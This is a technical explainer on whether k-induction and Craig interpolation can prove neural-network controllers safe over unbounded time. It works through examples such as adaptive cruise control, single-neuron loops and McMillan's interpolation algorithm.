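# Can k-induction and interpolation prove a neural-network controller safe for all time?

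## The control loop, and what a proof of safety for all time must contain

k-induction and interpolation are two methods for proving that a system never reaches a bad state, however long it runs. Both come from the verification of computer hardware and software, and both turn the question into logical formulas that an automatic solver can settle. In recent years researchers have begun to ask whether such proofs also work when a trained neural network makes the system's decisions.

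A neural-network controller repeatedly reads the state of a physical or computer system and outputs an action, with no fixed end. Each action changes the state, which becomes the controller's next input, so the controller and the system form a closed loop. Researchers have built such loops for cars, for antibiotic dosing and for the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet. The loop makes safety hard to check because a mistake's consequence can come much later. For example, a car may still be well short of an obstacle but already going too fast to brake in time (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026, *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*).

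### One car following another

Adaptive cruise control is a common test case, and *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) describes a version small enough to work through by hand. Two cars drive in a straight line, the lead car at a constant 28 m/s. Every tenth of a second, a network receives the gap between the cars and the rear car's speed, then speeds up or slows down the rear car at 1 m/s². A state is bad if the gap is zero or less. The network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and its training episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds of driving.

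Leaving out sensor error, two numbers are enough to describe the state: the gap d, in metres, and the closing speed w, which is how much faster the car behind is going. One step of the loop is then

d′ = d − 0.1·w  and  w′ = w + 0.1·a

where the primes mark the next state and a is +1 or −1, depending on the network's output. Suppose the car behind starts at 36 m/s, so that w = 8, and at least 40 metres back. (The starting region that Bacci and colleagues print includes gaps of 30 metres, which looks like a misprint. Losing 8 m/s at 1 m/s² uses up 32 metres, so no controller could avoid that crash, and yet they report controllers that they proved safe.)

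This description is an example of a transition system, which consists of a set of states, a set I of initial states, and a relation T that links each state to every state that can come next. The safety property P is the set of states that are not bad, here those with d > 0. In a closed loop, T combines the network's part, a = f(s), with the environment's part, which relates the state s, the action a and the next state s′. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2024) writes these two parts separately. The network always gives the same output for the same input, but a state can still have many possible successors because the lead driver may brake or the sensors may be slightly off. A proof has to cover all of them.

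Bounded-horizon safety means that no run reaches a bad state within a fixed number of steps, and unbounded-horizon safety extends this to any number of steps. Most tools for neural control loops prove only the bounded kind. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) makes the number of steps part of the definition of the system. A cruise-control benchmark in *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) has 50 steps of a tenth of a second each, and its set of unsafe states is empty after step 50, so a collision at 5.1 seconds would not count. A five-second guarantee may be enough for a manoeuvre that ends, but it offers little assurance for a car on a motorway. One reason these tools prove only bounded safety is that they push a set of possible states forward step by step, rounding it outward each time. The errors compound, as *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) notes,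 until the set is too loose to prove anything.

### Turning the loop into a formula

There are infinitely many starting states, so nobody can simulate them one at a time. A solver needs the whole network as a set of constraints. The networks in question mostly use ReLU neurons: each computes a weighted sum u of its inputs and outputs z = max(0, u). Bacci and colleagues encode this with one on/off variable δ per neuron and a constant M larger than any value the neuron can take:

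0 ≤ z − u ≤ M·δ  and  0 ≤ z ≤ M·(1 − δ),  with δ either 0 or 1

If δ is 0, the constraints force z = u and u cannot be negative, so the neuron is on. If δ is 1, they force z = 0 and u cannot be positive, so the neuron is off. With every δ fixed, the whole network is a linear function, and linear constraints are easy to solve. But the cruise controller has 128 hidden neurons, and so up to 2¹²⁸ on/off patterns. Solvers rule out most of these in bulk, but the problem is NP-complete, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

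The choice between braking and accelerating adds one linear inequality, which compares the network's two outputs. The cars' motion is already linear. Where the motion is not linear, as with a pole balanced on a moving cart, Bacci and colleagues divide the relevant states into boxes and compute for each box an interval that is certain to contain the true next value. The resulting formula allows all of the original model's behaviour and more, so a proof of safety carries over to the model, but a counterexample may be spurious.

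Two kinds of program can take such constraints. An SMT solver decides whether any values satisfy a formula that mixes logic and arithmetic. A neural-network verifier is more specialised and takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. With either one, the user describes a violation as the condition to be satisfied. The answer "satisfiable" comes with a concrete counterexample, while "unsatisfiable" means that no violation exists. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) gives the example of a toy network with two inputs and the claim that its output always exceeds 5. The query is for an input whose output is 5 or less, and the input (0, −1), with output 0, refutes the claim.

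The third possible outcome is no answer, because the program ran out of time, crashed or gave up. The scoring rules of the yearly verification competition give a fair idea of how much each outcome is worth. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a correct proof or a correct counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the claimed counterexample to check it, but there is no equally quick way to check an "unsatisfiable" answer given without a proof.

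The simplest way to apply a solver to a loop is bounded model checking, which Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (2003), in *Bounded Model Checking*, survey for digital circuits. It writes out n steps as one formula:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₙ₋₁, sₙ) ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ ¬P(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₙ))

The formula holds when s₀ is an initial state, each state follows from the one before, and at least one of them is bad. Biere and colleagues plant a fault in two programs that must never use a shared resource at the same time, then try the formula on them. Each state is two bits, one per program, and a bit is 1 when its program is using the resource. At n = 2 the formula has the solution 00, 10, 11, which is a run from the initial state to the forbidden one.

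For the cars, every copy of T contains a complete copy of the network, so fifty steps need 6,400 on/off variables. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the result covers n steps but not step n + 1. For a finite circuit, the search is complete once n is large enough for the formula to cover every reachable state. Biere and colleagues call that number the completeness threshold. The gap between two cars is a real number, so there are infinitely many states and such a threshold need not exist. Someone who keeps raising n on a safe system may never finish.

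### The set that no step leaves

A proof for all time has to treat every step at once, and the usual way to do that is induction. It needs a set of states, Inv, with three properties:

- Inv contains every initial state.
- No single step leaves Inv: if s is in Inv and T links s to s′, then s′ is in Inv too.
- Inv lies inside P.

A set with the first two properties is an inductive invariant. If it also lies inside P, it is an inductive strengthening of P, and it proves the system safe. Every run starts in Inv and stays there, so it never reaches a bad state. These conditions don't depend on the number of steps in a run, and each involves at most one step of the loop.

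The obvious candidate is P itself, and it usually fails. Take a gap of half a metre and a closing speed of 8 m/s. The cars have not touched, so the state is in P, but a tenth of a second later the gap is −0.3 metres whatever the network does. A usable Inv must leave out such doomed states. For the two cars, the following set does so:

d > 0, and if w > 0 then also d > w²/2 + w/10

This is the braking distance plus a little extra, because the controller acts only ten times a second. The set contains the initial states, since w = 8 requires 32.8 metres and the cars start at least 40 metres apart. It lies inside P by definition. Braking never leaves the set. If the car behind is closing in and brakes, the new gap is more than w²/2, and the new, lower closing speed requires at most that much. If it is not closing in, braking is harmless. Accelerating can leave the set, so when the car behind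 is closing in, it is safe to accelerate only if d > w²/2 + 0.3·w + 0.015. At a closing speed of 2 m/s, the set contains all gaps above 2.2 metres, and the network must brake at those up to 2.615 metres.

Safety for all time now depends on how the network behaves in that narrow strip of states. A neural-network verifier can check this once straight lines have replaced the curved edges. This check needs one copy of the network, whereas fifty steps of bounded model checking needed fifty. Published proofs divide the work similarly. Sirman and colleagues proved that a network dosing the antibiotic vancomycin never pushes a modelled patient's blood level past the toxic limit. They used a proof assistant, a program that checks human-written proofs, to handle the drug's course through the body, so the verifier only had to establish a condition on a single dose. *Verification of Autonomous Neural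 Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) likewise reduces the highway-driving proof to showing that every input inside an invariant leads to an allowed output. In both cases people supplied the invariant, as they did for the two cars above.

A system is safe for all time exactly when an inductive strengthening exists. If the system is safe, the set of all reachable states is an inductive strengthening. It contains the initial states, which a run reaches after zero steps, and it contains no bad state. No step leaves it, because any state that follows a reachable state is also reachable. The reachable set is also the smallest inductive invariant, since any other must contain the initial states and every state reachable from them.

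Unfortunately, this does not show how to write the set down. The reachable states of a loop with even a small network can form a shape that no manageable formula describes, and perhaps no finite formula at all. In practice one looks for a larger, simpler set that still fits inside P, and success depends heavily on which shapes one allows. Bacci and colleagues tried three kinds on one trained cruise controller, with the absolute positions of both cars as part of the state. Rectangles were too coarse, and the computed set grew until it included a gap of zero between the cars. Octagons can express the difference between two positions, so they ruled out a gap of zero, but the lead car's position increases forever and the computation never reached a set that the loop stays inside. A custom shape that bounded the gap and ignored absolute position gave a proof of safety, so the first two attempts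 had failed because of the shapes, not because the controller was unsafe.

Even a good candidate can be too hard to check. Zhou and Tripakis gave the SMT solver Z3 the full one-step condition for loops with networks of various sizes, and Z3 hit the one-hour limit on every network larger than two layers of 56 neurons. Neural-network verifiers can handle much bigger networks, but the ones Zhou and Tripakis considered could not accept an equation like x′ = x + 0.1a, which relates the network's input to its output.

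### Safety, liveness and the question

An inductive invariant by itself proves only safety properties. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) used finite runs to distinguish safety from liveness. If a run violates a safety property, it does so at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can repair it. "The cars never touch" is a safety property. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, so no finite run can violate it, because the good thing may still happen later. Amir and colleagues give an example for Aurora, a neural network that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. If conditions on the line stay excellent, Aurora should eventually raise its rate. Keeping the rate steady for an hour would not violate this property.

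A controller can be safe but useless, like one that always brakes and so never hits the car in front. Ruling out such a controller requires a second property, a liveness property, such as the car eventually closing to some following distance. Proving liveness also requires a different kind of argument, usually based on a quantity that decreases during a run and cannot decrease forever.

Proving safety for all time, given a trained ReLU network, a model of its environment and a property P, requires an inductive strengthening of P that a solver can check, or an equivalent argument. k-induction relaxes the inductive step by assuming several safe states in a row, where ordinary induction assumes one. Interpolation builds a candidate for Inv from the solver's proof that a bounded formula is unsatisfiable. The question is for which learned controllers either method can prove safety at every step,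 and for which the best available result is still a proof for n steps.

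## Theory: how k-induction works, and why it still needs a stronger property

In the cruise-control example, a person removed the doomed states from P. k-induction leaves P unchanged and instead assumes k safe states in a row, which should exclude the doomed states if they have no long safe history.

### The base case and the step case

For a chosen k, a solver has to prove two formulas:

Base: I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₂, sₖ₋₁) → P(s₀) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁)

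Step: P(s₀) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) → P(sₖ)

The base case is bounded model checking over the first k states of every run. In the step case, s₀ can be any state, reachable or not. With k = 1, the two formulas are ordinary induction on P.

If the base case fails, the solver's counterexample is a real violation. If the step case fails, the counterexample is a run of k safe states followed by a bad one, which is a real violation only if its first state is reachable. The usual response is to raise k and try again. A step case that holds for k also holds for k + 1, because the assumption is stronger.

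The two formulas together do prove safety for all time. Suppose both hold and some run still reaches a bad state. Let sₘ be the first bad state in that run. The base case covers the first k states, so m is at least k, and the k states just before sₘ are all safe. The step case then makes sₘ safe too, which is a contradiction. (The argument assumes that every state has a successor, so that the base case misses no run that stops early. A control loop that repeats without end satisfies this.)

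The method goes back to Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck's *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver* (2000). They wanted to check circuits for the chip maker Xilinx, and one of their tests was a 1,000-bit Johnson counter, a circuit that cycles through 2,000 of its 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. Bounded model checking would have to follow the whole cycle to cover them. k-induction needed k = 3 (which the paper calls depth 2, because it counts from zero) and took 44 seconds. TU Graz's lecture slides, *Verifying Reachability Properties with k-induction* (2026), give a simpler example, in which a program repeatedly counts from 0 to n and returns to 0. The claim is that the count stays below n + 1. An exhaustive search takes n steps to check this, while ordinary induction proves it in one.

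### Why the states in a path should differ

A single unreachable state can make the step case fail for every k. In an example from de Moura, Rueß and Sorea's *Bounded Model Checking and Induction* (2003), such a state is safe but can step either to itself or to a bad state, so a path can stay there for any number of steps before reaching the bad state. Sheeran and colleagues dealt with this by adding a condition to the step case that all states in the path must be different (sᵢ ≠ sⱼ whenever i < j).

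The proof remains sound. If a run reaches a bad state, cutting out its loops leaves a run that still reaches a bad state but never repeats a state. It is therefore enough to show that no run without repeated states reaches a bad state.

For a finite system, the extra rule also makes the method complete, meaning that every safe system has a proof at some k. A system with N states has no path of N + 1 different states, so at k = N the assumptions of the step case contradict each other and the step case holds trivially. The rule adds one inequality for each pair of states on the path, about k²/2 in all.

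The rule has no effect in many neural control loops, because the next state depends only on the current one. In such a loop, a run that repeats a state stays in the same cycle forever, so a run of safe states that ends in a bad one cannot contain a repetition. The rule matters when the same state can lead to different next states, for instance because the lead driver may or may not brake.

The rule also does not make k-induction complete for every system with infinitely many states, because such a system can have arbitrarily long paths of different states. De Moura and colleagues prove that the method is complete exactly when the length of these paths has an upper bound. Their theorem also allows a looser notion of "the same state", which lets it cover timed automata, whose clocks take infinitely many values that fall into finitely many equivalent regions. They also give a very small system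 in which an integer x starts at 0 and grows by 2 at every step, and the claim is that x never equals 3. The induction step fails for every k, because a path starting from 3 − 2k passes through k different, safe odd numbers and then reaches 3. The invariant "x is even" proves the claim immediately.

### A controller with a delayed command

In the following loop, a second safe state is exactly what the proof needs. The state is a pair (x, y), where x is a position and y is a command waiting in a queue. At each step the queued command becomes the new position, and a controller with one ReLU neuron queues the next command:

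x′ = y  and  y′ = 0.5·max(0, x)

The loop starts at (0, 0), and it is safe as long as x ≤ 1.

For k = 1 the step case fails, because the state (0, 2) is safe, with position 0, but the next position is 2. For k = 2, take two safe states in a row, (x₀, y₀) and (x₁, y₁). The next position is x₂ = y₁ = 0.5·max(0, x₀), which is at most 0.5 because x₀ ≤ 1, so the step case holds. The base case also holds, because the first two states are both (0, 0). Together, the two cases prove that the loop is safe for all time.

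A solver reaches the same result by splitting on the neuron. If the neuron is on at the first step, a violation needs x₀ > 2, which contradicts x₀ ≤ 1. If it is off, x₂ is 0. The check at k = 1 failed because it allowed a queued command of 2. No safe state could have produced that command, because the controller never queues more than half the current position, but a single state does not show how its command was queued. The proof works for any start with x and y both at most 1, not only for (0, 0), where the loop never moves.

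### The ordinary invariant behind the proof

A proof by k-induction contains an ordinary inductive invariant, even though nobody wrote one down. Let the loop be deterministic, with f(s) as the state after s, and let Sₖ be the set of states where P holds now and for the next k − 1 steps:

Sₖ = { s : P(s) ∧ P(f(s)) ∧ … ∧ P(fᵏ⁻¹(s)) }

If P is k-inductive, then Sₖ is an inductive strengthening of P. The base case establishes that Sₖ contains the initial states, and Sₖ lies inside P by definition. No step leaves Sₖ, because if s is in Sₖ, then f(s) and the k − 2 states after it are already safe, and the step case guarantees that fᵏ(s) is safe as well, so f(s) is in Sₖ.

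For the delayed command, S₂ contains the states where the position is at most 1 now and at the next step. The next position is y, so S₂ is the set where x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1. Every step from S₂ stays in S₂, because the new position is y, which is at most 1, and the new command is at most 0.5. k-induction obtained the missing condition on y by unrolling the loop once.

*Interpolating Strong Induction* (V K, Vizel and colleagues, 2019) describes a circuit where the same thing happens. A counter runs up to 64 and resets to 0, and the property is that it stays below 66. Ordinary induction fails because 65 is safe but leads to 66. The proof succeeds at k = 2 because no state leads to 65. Ordinary induction also succeeds if "the count is not 65" is added to the property. V K and colleagues note that such a strengthened property can be exponentially larger than the k-inductive one in the worst case,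 though in practice the two tend to be similar in size.

When the environment has choices, Sₖ must contain the states from which every possible run stays safe for k − 1 steps. *Property-Directed k-Induction* (Jovanović and Dutertre, 2016) gives an example in which x′ = 0.6x + 0.4y and y takes an arbitrary new value between −1 and 1 at each step. Both variables start at 0, and the property is |x| < 1. Ordinary induction fails because an arbitrary state might have y = 10. At k = 2, the second state has a predecessor, so its y is between −1 and 1, and so is the next x. The set S₂ adds the condition |0.6x + 0.4y| < 1.

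In general, "every possible run" puts a quantifier into the formula, and some logics have no quantifier-free formula for the resulting set. *Advanced Symbolic Analysis Tools for Fault-Tolerant Integrated Distributed Systems* (Dutertre, Jovanović and Navas, 2018) reports that k-induction proves some properties that ordinary induction cannot. This is possible because the invariant exists as a set, but the solver's language has no formula for it. ReLU networks with linear dynamics avoid this problem because quantifiers can always be eliminated in linear real arithmetic, although the resulting formula may be very large.

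The conversion also lets another program check a k-induction result. A k-induction tool does not output an inductive invariant, so Yu, Froleyks and colleagues (2022), in *Stratified Certification for k-Induction*, construct one without quantifiers by enlarging the state. Their new system stores the last k states and k bits that record how many of those slots the run has filled. If P is k-inductive in the original circuit, a matching property is inductive in the enlarged one, and six solver queries and one quick syntactic test confirm it. The user then has to trust the solver but not the k-induction tool. Yu and colleagues built this for circuits whose variables have finitely many values.

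### A loop that defeats every k

S₁ is P itself, and each further step of unrolling can only remove states, so S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ S₃ and so on. The step case for k holds exactly when Sₖ = Sₖ₊₁, meaning that looking one step further ahead finds no new states that lead to a violation. The sets shrink toward the set of states from which the loop is safe forever, which is the largest inductive strengthening of P. k-induction finds a proof only if the sets stop shrinking after finitely many steps.

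One neuron is enough to make it go on forever. Take

x′ = x + max(0, x)

with a start anywhere in [−1, 0] and the property x ≤ 1. A negative or zero x stays where it is, so the loop is plainly safe. A positive x doubles at every step. Now start the step case from 1.5/2ᵏ. The next states are 1.5/2ᵏ⁻¹, 1.5/2ᵏ⁻² and so on up to 0.75, which makes k safe states, and then comes 1.5. This works for every k, so k-induction never proves the property. Requiring distinct states does not help, because these are all different. Nor does restricting x to a bounded interval, because they all lie between 0 and 1.5.

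S₁ is x ≤ 1, S₂ is x ≤ 1/2, S₃ is x ≤ 1/4, and each has a thin strip at its upper edge from which the next step leaves the set. Their limit, x ≤ 0, contains the initial states, lies inside the property, and has no step leaving it, so it proves safety by one-step induction. As k increases, the sets Sₖ get closer to this limit but never reach it. Interpolation can propose sets outside the sequence, so it has a chance of finding the limit.

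On a real computer, the step case eventually holds, but only at a large k. In double precision, the standard 64-bit format, the smallest positive number is 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴, so the state set is finite and the completeness result applies. Doubling is exact in this format, so a run from the smallest number passes through 1,075 safe states, from 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴ up to 2⁰ = 1, before reaching the unsafe state 2. The step case therefore fails at k = 1,075 and first holds at k = 1,076. With a network the size of the cruise controller's instead of the single neuron, the query at k = 1,076 would contain 137,728 on/off choices.

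### What a larger k costs

The step query contains k copies of the transition relation, which for a closed loop means k copies of the network. Amir and colleagues used k = 5 for one property of Aurora, the controller that sets a computer's sending rate. Aurora's network has one hidden layer of 48 ReLU neurons, each either on or off, so using five copies instead of one raises the number of on/off patterns from 2⁴⁸ to 2²⁴⁰. Amir and colleagues warn that copying the network can make the running time grow exponentially.

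Circuit verification has the same problem, although its transition relations are often simpler. When Sheeran and colleagues added one, two and three pipeline stages to an 11-bit counter, the required k rose from 3 to 7 to 11 and the time from 46 to 283 to 526 seconds. They attributed part of the increase to how they had written the property. V K and colleagues report that the queries become very hard as k grows and usually succeed only for small k. They add that hardware verifiers have mostly moved to interpolation and property-directed reachability, a method that builds an inductive strengthening piece by piece from one-step queries.

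The two-car example gives a lower limit on k. If the gap is 32.4 metres, the closing speed is 8 m/s and the network correctly brakes all the way, the closing speed falls by 0.1 m/s per step and the cars touch at step 80, after 80 safe states. So k must be at least 81, and the query contains at least 10,368 on/off variables. At a closing speed of 16 m/s, braking takes 160 steps and k must be at least 161. Without a limit on the closing speed, no k is large enough, however well the network drives. Checking the braking-distance invariant from the previous section takes only one copy of the network.

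*K-Induction without Unrolling*, by Gurfinkel and Ivrii, gives an algorithm that decides whether a property is k-inductive using a single copy of the transition relation. It searches backwards from the bad states one step at a time, excluding the states it has already dealt with. When the property is k-inductive, it outputs an ordinary inductive strengthening. But the proof that the search terminates assumes finitely many states. On the doubling loop with real numbers, the search could go back through ever smaller values of x without end.

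Dutertre and colleagues combined k-induction with a property-directed method and let the user cap k. They found that the best cap depends on the problem. A low cap tends to work better when the transition relation is complex, and a high cap when the system has no simple inductive invariant. A closed loop with a trained network may well have both features, in which case either choice of cap would have a drawback.

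### Supplying the missing facts

People who verify software have known for a long time that k-induction rarely works unaided. The project page for *Boosting k‑Induction with Continuously‑Refined Invariants* puts it bluntly: in software verification the method works only with auxiliary invariants. An auxiliary invariant A is a fact about every reachable state that someone has already proved by other means. It strengthens the assumption of the step case:

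A(s₀) ∧ P(s₀) ∧ … ∧ A(sₖ₋₁) ∧ P(sₖ₋₁) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) → P(sₖ)

Since every reachable state satisfies A, this excludes only unreachable states, so the proof remains sound. A need not imply P, so it can be much weaker than a full strengthening.

*Combining k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants* (Beyer, Dangl and Wendler, 2015) shows that k-induction can fail for lack of one simple fact. In its example program, a variable s cycles through 1, 2, 3 and 4. The program adds one to x₁ when s is 1 and one to x₂ when s is 2, and the property is that x₁ = x₂ whenever s is 1. Although a full cycle takes only four steps, k-induction fails for every k, because the step case may start from s = −k with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The program then counts up to s = 1, where x₁ and x₂ are still unequal. Every earlier state satisfies the property trivially, since s is not yet 1. In a real run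 s is never negative, but the step case doesn't include that fact. Adding s ≥ 1 gives a proof at k = 4. Also adding that s ≤ 4 and that x₁ = x₂ whenever s is not 2 reduces the required k to 2.

The facts used to strengthen the assumption must be proved first. Beyer and colleagues describe an earlier tool, ESBMC, whose step case kept some variables at their initial values instead of letting them be arbitrary. This strengthened the assumption without an invariant to justify it, and the tool reported a faulty program as safe.

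Tools can find auxiliary invariants automatically in several ways. Beyer and colleagues run k-induction in parallel with a lightweight interval analysis, which tracks a lower and an upper bound for each variable. They keep refining the analysis while the proof fails. *Augmenting Interpolation-Based Model Checking with Auxiliary Invariants* (2024) also lists property-directed reachability and templates that a tool fills in and then tests.

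Whether the proof succeeds depends on whether the chosen technique can express the missing fact. For one program in *Software Verification with PDR* (2019), k-induction needs the invariant that two variables, y and z, are always equal. Three invariant generators failed to find it, even in combination, but a fourth, based on property-directed reachability, did.

Interval analysis works very well on the doubling loop. It starts with [−1, 0], computes that one step leads back to [−1, 0], and so proves x ≤ 0 at once. With that fact, the step case holds at k = 1. De Moura and colleagues propose another technique, but it fails on this loop. It strengthens the property by excluding the states from which the step case failed. At k = 1 this turns x ≤ 1 into x ≤ 1/2, then into x ≤ 1/4, and so on through the same endless sequence as before.

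Intervals also fail when safety depends on a relation between variables. Jovanović and Dutertre give the loop x′ = x + y, y′ = y/2, which starts at x = 0 and y = 0.5 and must keep x below 1. The proof uses x + 2y ≤ 1, which holds throughout a run because x + 2y never changes. Separate bounds on x and y are not enough, because from the corner where both are largest, the next step always takes x past its bound. The same problem arises with the two cars. Any box of gaps and closing speeds that includes a positive closing speed has a corner where the gap is smallest and the cars are approaching fastest, and the next step from there leaves the box. A useful auxiliary invariant must therefore relate the gap to the closing speed, as the braking-distance formula does.

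## Theory: how a refutation yields an invariant, and when interpolation converges

When a solver reports that a bounded formula is unsatisfiable, it can also output a refutation, a step-by-step proof that no values satisfy the formula. k-induction does not use this proof, but the proof contains a reason why the first n steps are safe, and that reason may also hold for later steps. If a refutation for three steps of the doubling loop relies only on x never rising above zero, its reasoning does not depend on there being three steps. Interpolation extracts such reasons and tests whether they are inductive.

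### McMillan's algorithm

Suppose two formulas A and B contradict each other. A Craig interpolant for them is a formula J such that

- A implies J,
- J contradicts B, and
- J uses only variables that occur in both A and B.

The logician William Craig proved in 1957 that such a formula always exists in first-order logic. Decades later McMillan (2003), in *Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking*, used interpolants to prove circuits safe. His algorithm cuts the formula of bounded model checking in two after the first step:

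A: R(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁)

B: T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₙ₋₁, sₙ) ∧ (¬P(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₙ))

R is a set of starting states, initially I. Only s₁ occurs in both A and B, so an interpolant describes a set of states. This set contains every state that R can reach in one step, because A implies the interpolant. It contains no bad state, and no state that leads to a bad state within n − 1 further steps, because the interpolant contradicts B. Any set that meets these two conditions is possible, and the set usually contains many states that no run reaches.

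The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Check that no initial state is bad, and set R to I.
2. Ask the solver whether A and B can hold together.
3. If they can and R is still I, the solver has found a real violation. If R has grown, the violation may be spurious, because it may start from a state that no run reaches. Raise n and start again with R = I.
4. If they cannot, extract an interpolant J from the refutation.
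5. If J lies inside R, stop, because the system is safe. Otherwise add J to R and go back to step 2.

When the algorithm stops at step 5, R is an inductive strengthening of P. R contains the initial states. Every step from R leads into J, which lies inside R, so no step leaves R. R contains no bad state because the initial states passed the first check and each interpolant excludes bad states.

McMillan tried the algorithm on 20 properties of the instruction cache in a Sun microprocessor and proved 19 of them. The standard method of the time, which stores sets of reachable states as decision diagrams, proved none within a half-hour limit. Two decades later, *Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking Revisited* (Beyer, Lee and Wendler, 2025) still describes the algorithm as state of the art for hardware and adapts it to software.

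### Reading an interpolant off a proof

For linear inequalities, the recipe rests on Farkas' lemma. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, we can multiply each one by a non-negative number, called its Farkas coefficient, and add the results so that all the variables cancel and a false statement such as 0 ≤ −2 remains. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (Rümmer, 2025) explains that adding only the multiplied inequalities from A gives an interpolant.

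The doubling loop, x′ = x + max(0, x), shows this with small numbers. It starts in [−1, 0] and must keep x ≤ 1. With one step unrolled, A says that −1 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0 and x₁ = x₀ + max(0, x₀), and B says that x₁ > 1. The neuron is either on, so that x₁ = 2x₀, or off, so that x₁ = x₀. In each case A's inequalities, written with 0 on the left, add up as follows:

On: 2·(0 ≤ −x₀) + 1·(0 ≤ 2x₀ − x₁) gives 0 ≤ −x₁

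Off: 1·(0 ≤ −x₀) + 1·(0 ≤ x₀ − x₁) gives 0 ≤ −x₁

In both cases, A's share of the sum, x₁ ≤ 0, is an interpolant. It follows from A because it is a sum of A's inequalities with non-negative multipliers. It contradicts B because adding B's inequality, 0 < x₁ − 1, gives 0 < −1. It doesn't contain x₀ because the full sum has no variables, and B has no x₀ term that could cancel one in A's share.

The interpolants from the two cases must be combined into one formula, J. The neuron here belongs to A, which allows either phase, so J must allow whatever either phase can produce. Joining the interpolants with "or" does this, and here gives x₁ ≤ 0 again. For a neuron in B, J must rule out a violation in both phases, so the interpolants are joined with "and". For example, suppose a second step is unrolled and the violation is x₂ > 1. If the second neuron is on, then x₂ = 2x₁, and the contradiction requires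 x₁ ≤ 0, which follows from A. If it is off, then x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ = x₁, which contradicts x₂ > 1 without using A, so the interpolant is "true". Joining these two interpolants with "and" gives x₁ ≤ 0 once more.

A solver rarely goes through every combination of phases like this. Instead, it derives new clauses by resolution, inferring "C or D" from "p or C" and "not p or D", until it reaches the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. The proof starts from the clauses of A, the clauses of B, and lemmas stating that certain inequalities cannot all hold. *Efficient Generation of Craig Interpolants in Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Cimatti, Griggio and Sebastiani, 2009) describes how to attach a partial interpolant to each line of the proof. Each lemma gets its Farkas interpolant, each clause of A gets the part of itself that uses shared variables, and each clause of B gets "true". Where the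 proof resolves on p, the method joins the two partial interpolants with "or" if p occurs only in A, and with "and" otherwise. The formula attached to the empty clause is the interpolant for A and B.

Extracting the interpolant takes time proportional to the length of the proof, but the proof can be exponentially long, and the interpolant is about as large as the proof. McMillan found his interpolants highly redundant and simplified them before continuing. The interpolant's size could matter a great deal for a closed loop. With 128 neurons in the first step, J may be a large Boolean combination of half-spaces. In the next round J becomes part of R, and the solver has to split on J's pieces as well as on the neurons.

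### One loop, many interpolants

At n = 1, x₁ ≤ 0 is one of many valid first interpolants, because every set x ≤ t with t between 0 and 1 contains the states reachable in one step and excludes the bad ones.

If the solver returns t = 0, R becomes x ≤ 0. The next round yields x ≤ 0 again, which lies inside R, so the proof is complete. The proof needs only one neuron per query, even though k-induction fails on this loop for every k.

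Now suppose the solver always returns the weakest interpolant, meaning the largest set allowed. The first one is x ≤ 1. In the second round the solver starts from x = 1, steps to 2 and reports a spurious violation, so the algorithm raises n to 2 and starts again. J must now exclude every state that reaches a bad one in one more step, so the weakest choice is x ≤ 1/2. That fails too, because of the run 1/2, 1, 2. At n = 3 the weakest choice is x ≤ 1/4, which fails because of the run 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2. The bound keeps halving and never reaches zero.

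These are the sets S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on from k-induction. The same match holds in any deterministic system, because the weakest interpolant at n is the set of states from which no violation occurs within n − 1 steps, which is the definition of Sₙ. The second round then succeeds exactly when no step leaves Sₙ, which is the step case of k-induction. So with the weakest interpolants, McMillan's algorithm can't prove anything that k-induction can't, and any advantage has to come from a solver that returns stronger ones.

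The same refutation, with the same coefficients, gives both ends of the range. A's share of the sum gives x₁ ≤ 0, and negating B's share, x₁ > 1, gives x₁ ≤ 1. A user may not know which of these rules a solver follows, but on this loop the rule determines whether the search finds a proof in two rounds or never terminates.

It would be wrong to conclude that stronger is always better. Consider another loop with one neuron,

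x′ = 0.5·max(0, x) + 0.5

which starts at 0 and must keep x ≤ 2. The strongest interpolant contains exactly the states that R can reach in one step. With that choice R grows from {0} to {0, 0.5}, then {0, 0.5, 0.75}, and so on towards 1, gaining one point per round forever. The weakest choice, x ≤ 2, works at once, since a step from any such state gives at most 1.5.

Rümmer gives an example from ordinary software in which two interpolants both look reasonable and neither is obviously better beforehand. A program computes Fibonacci numbers by starting from the pair (a, b) = (0, 1) and repeatedly replacing (a, b) with (b, a + b). The claim is that a is never negative when the program ends. For an unrolling of two iterations, "b ≥ 1" and "a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0" are both valid interpolants, but only the second is inductive. The pair (−5, 1) satisfies the first but leads to (1, −4), which violates it.

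### Why finite systems always end

In a finite system, a bad choice of interpolant can delay an answer but cannot prevent one. McMillan's proof uses the reverse depth d, the smallest number such that every state that can reach a bad state can do so within d steps. Once n − 1 is at least d, an interpolant cannot contain any state that leads to a bad one in any number of steps. So if the system is safe, no later round at this n can produce a spurious violation. Each round then either adds new states to R or ends the proof, and the proof must end because there are only finitely many states to add.

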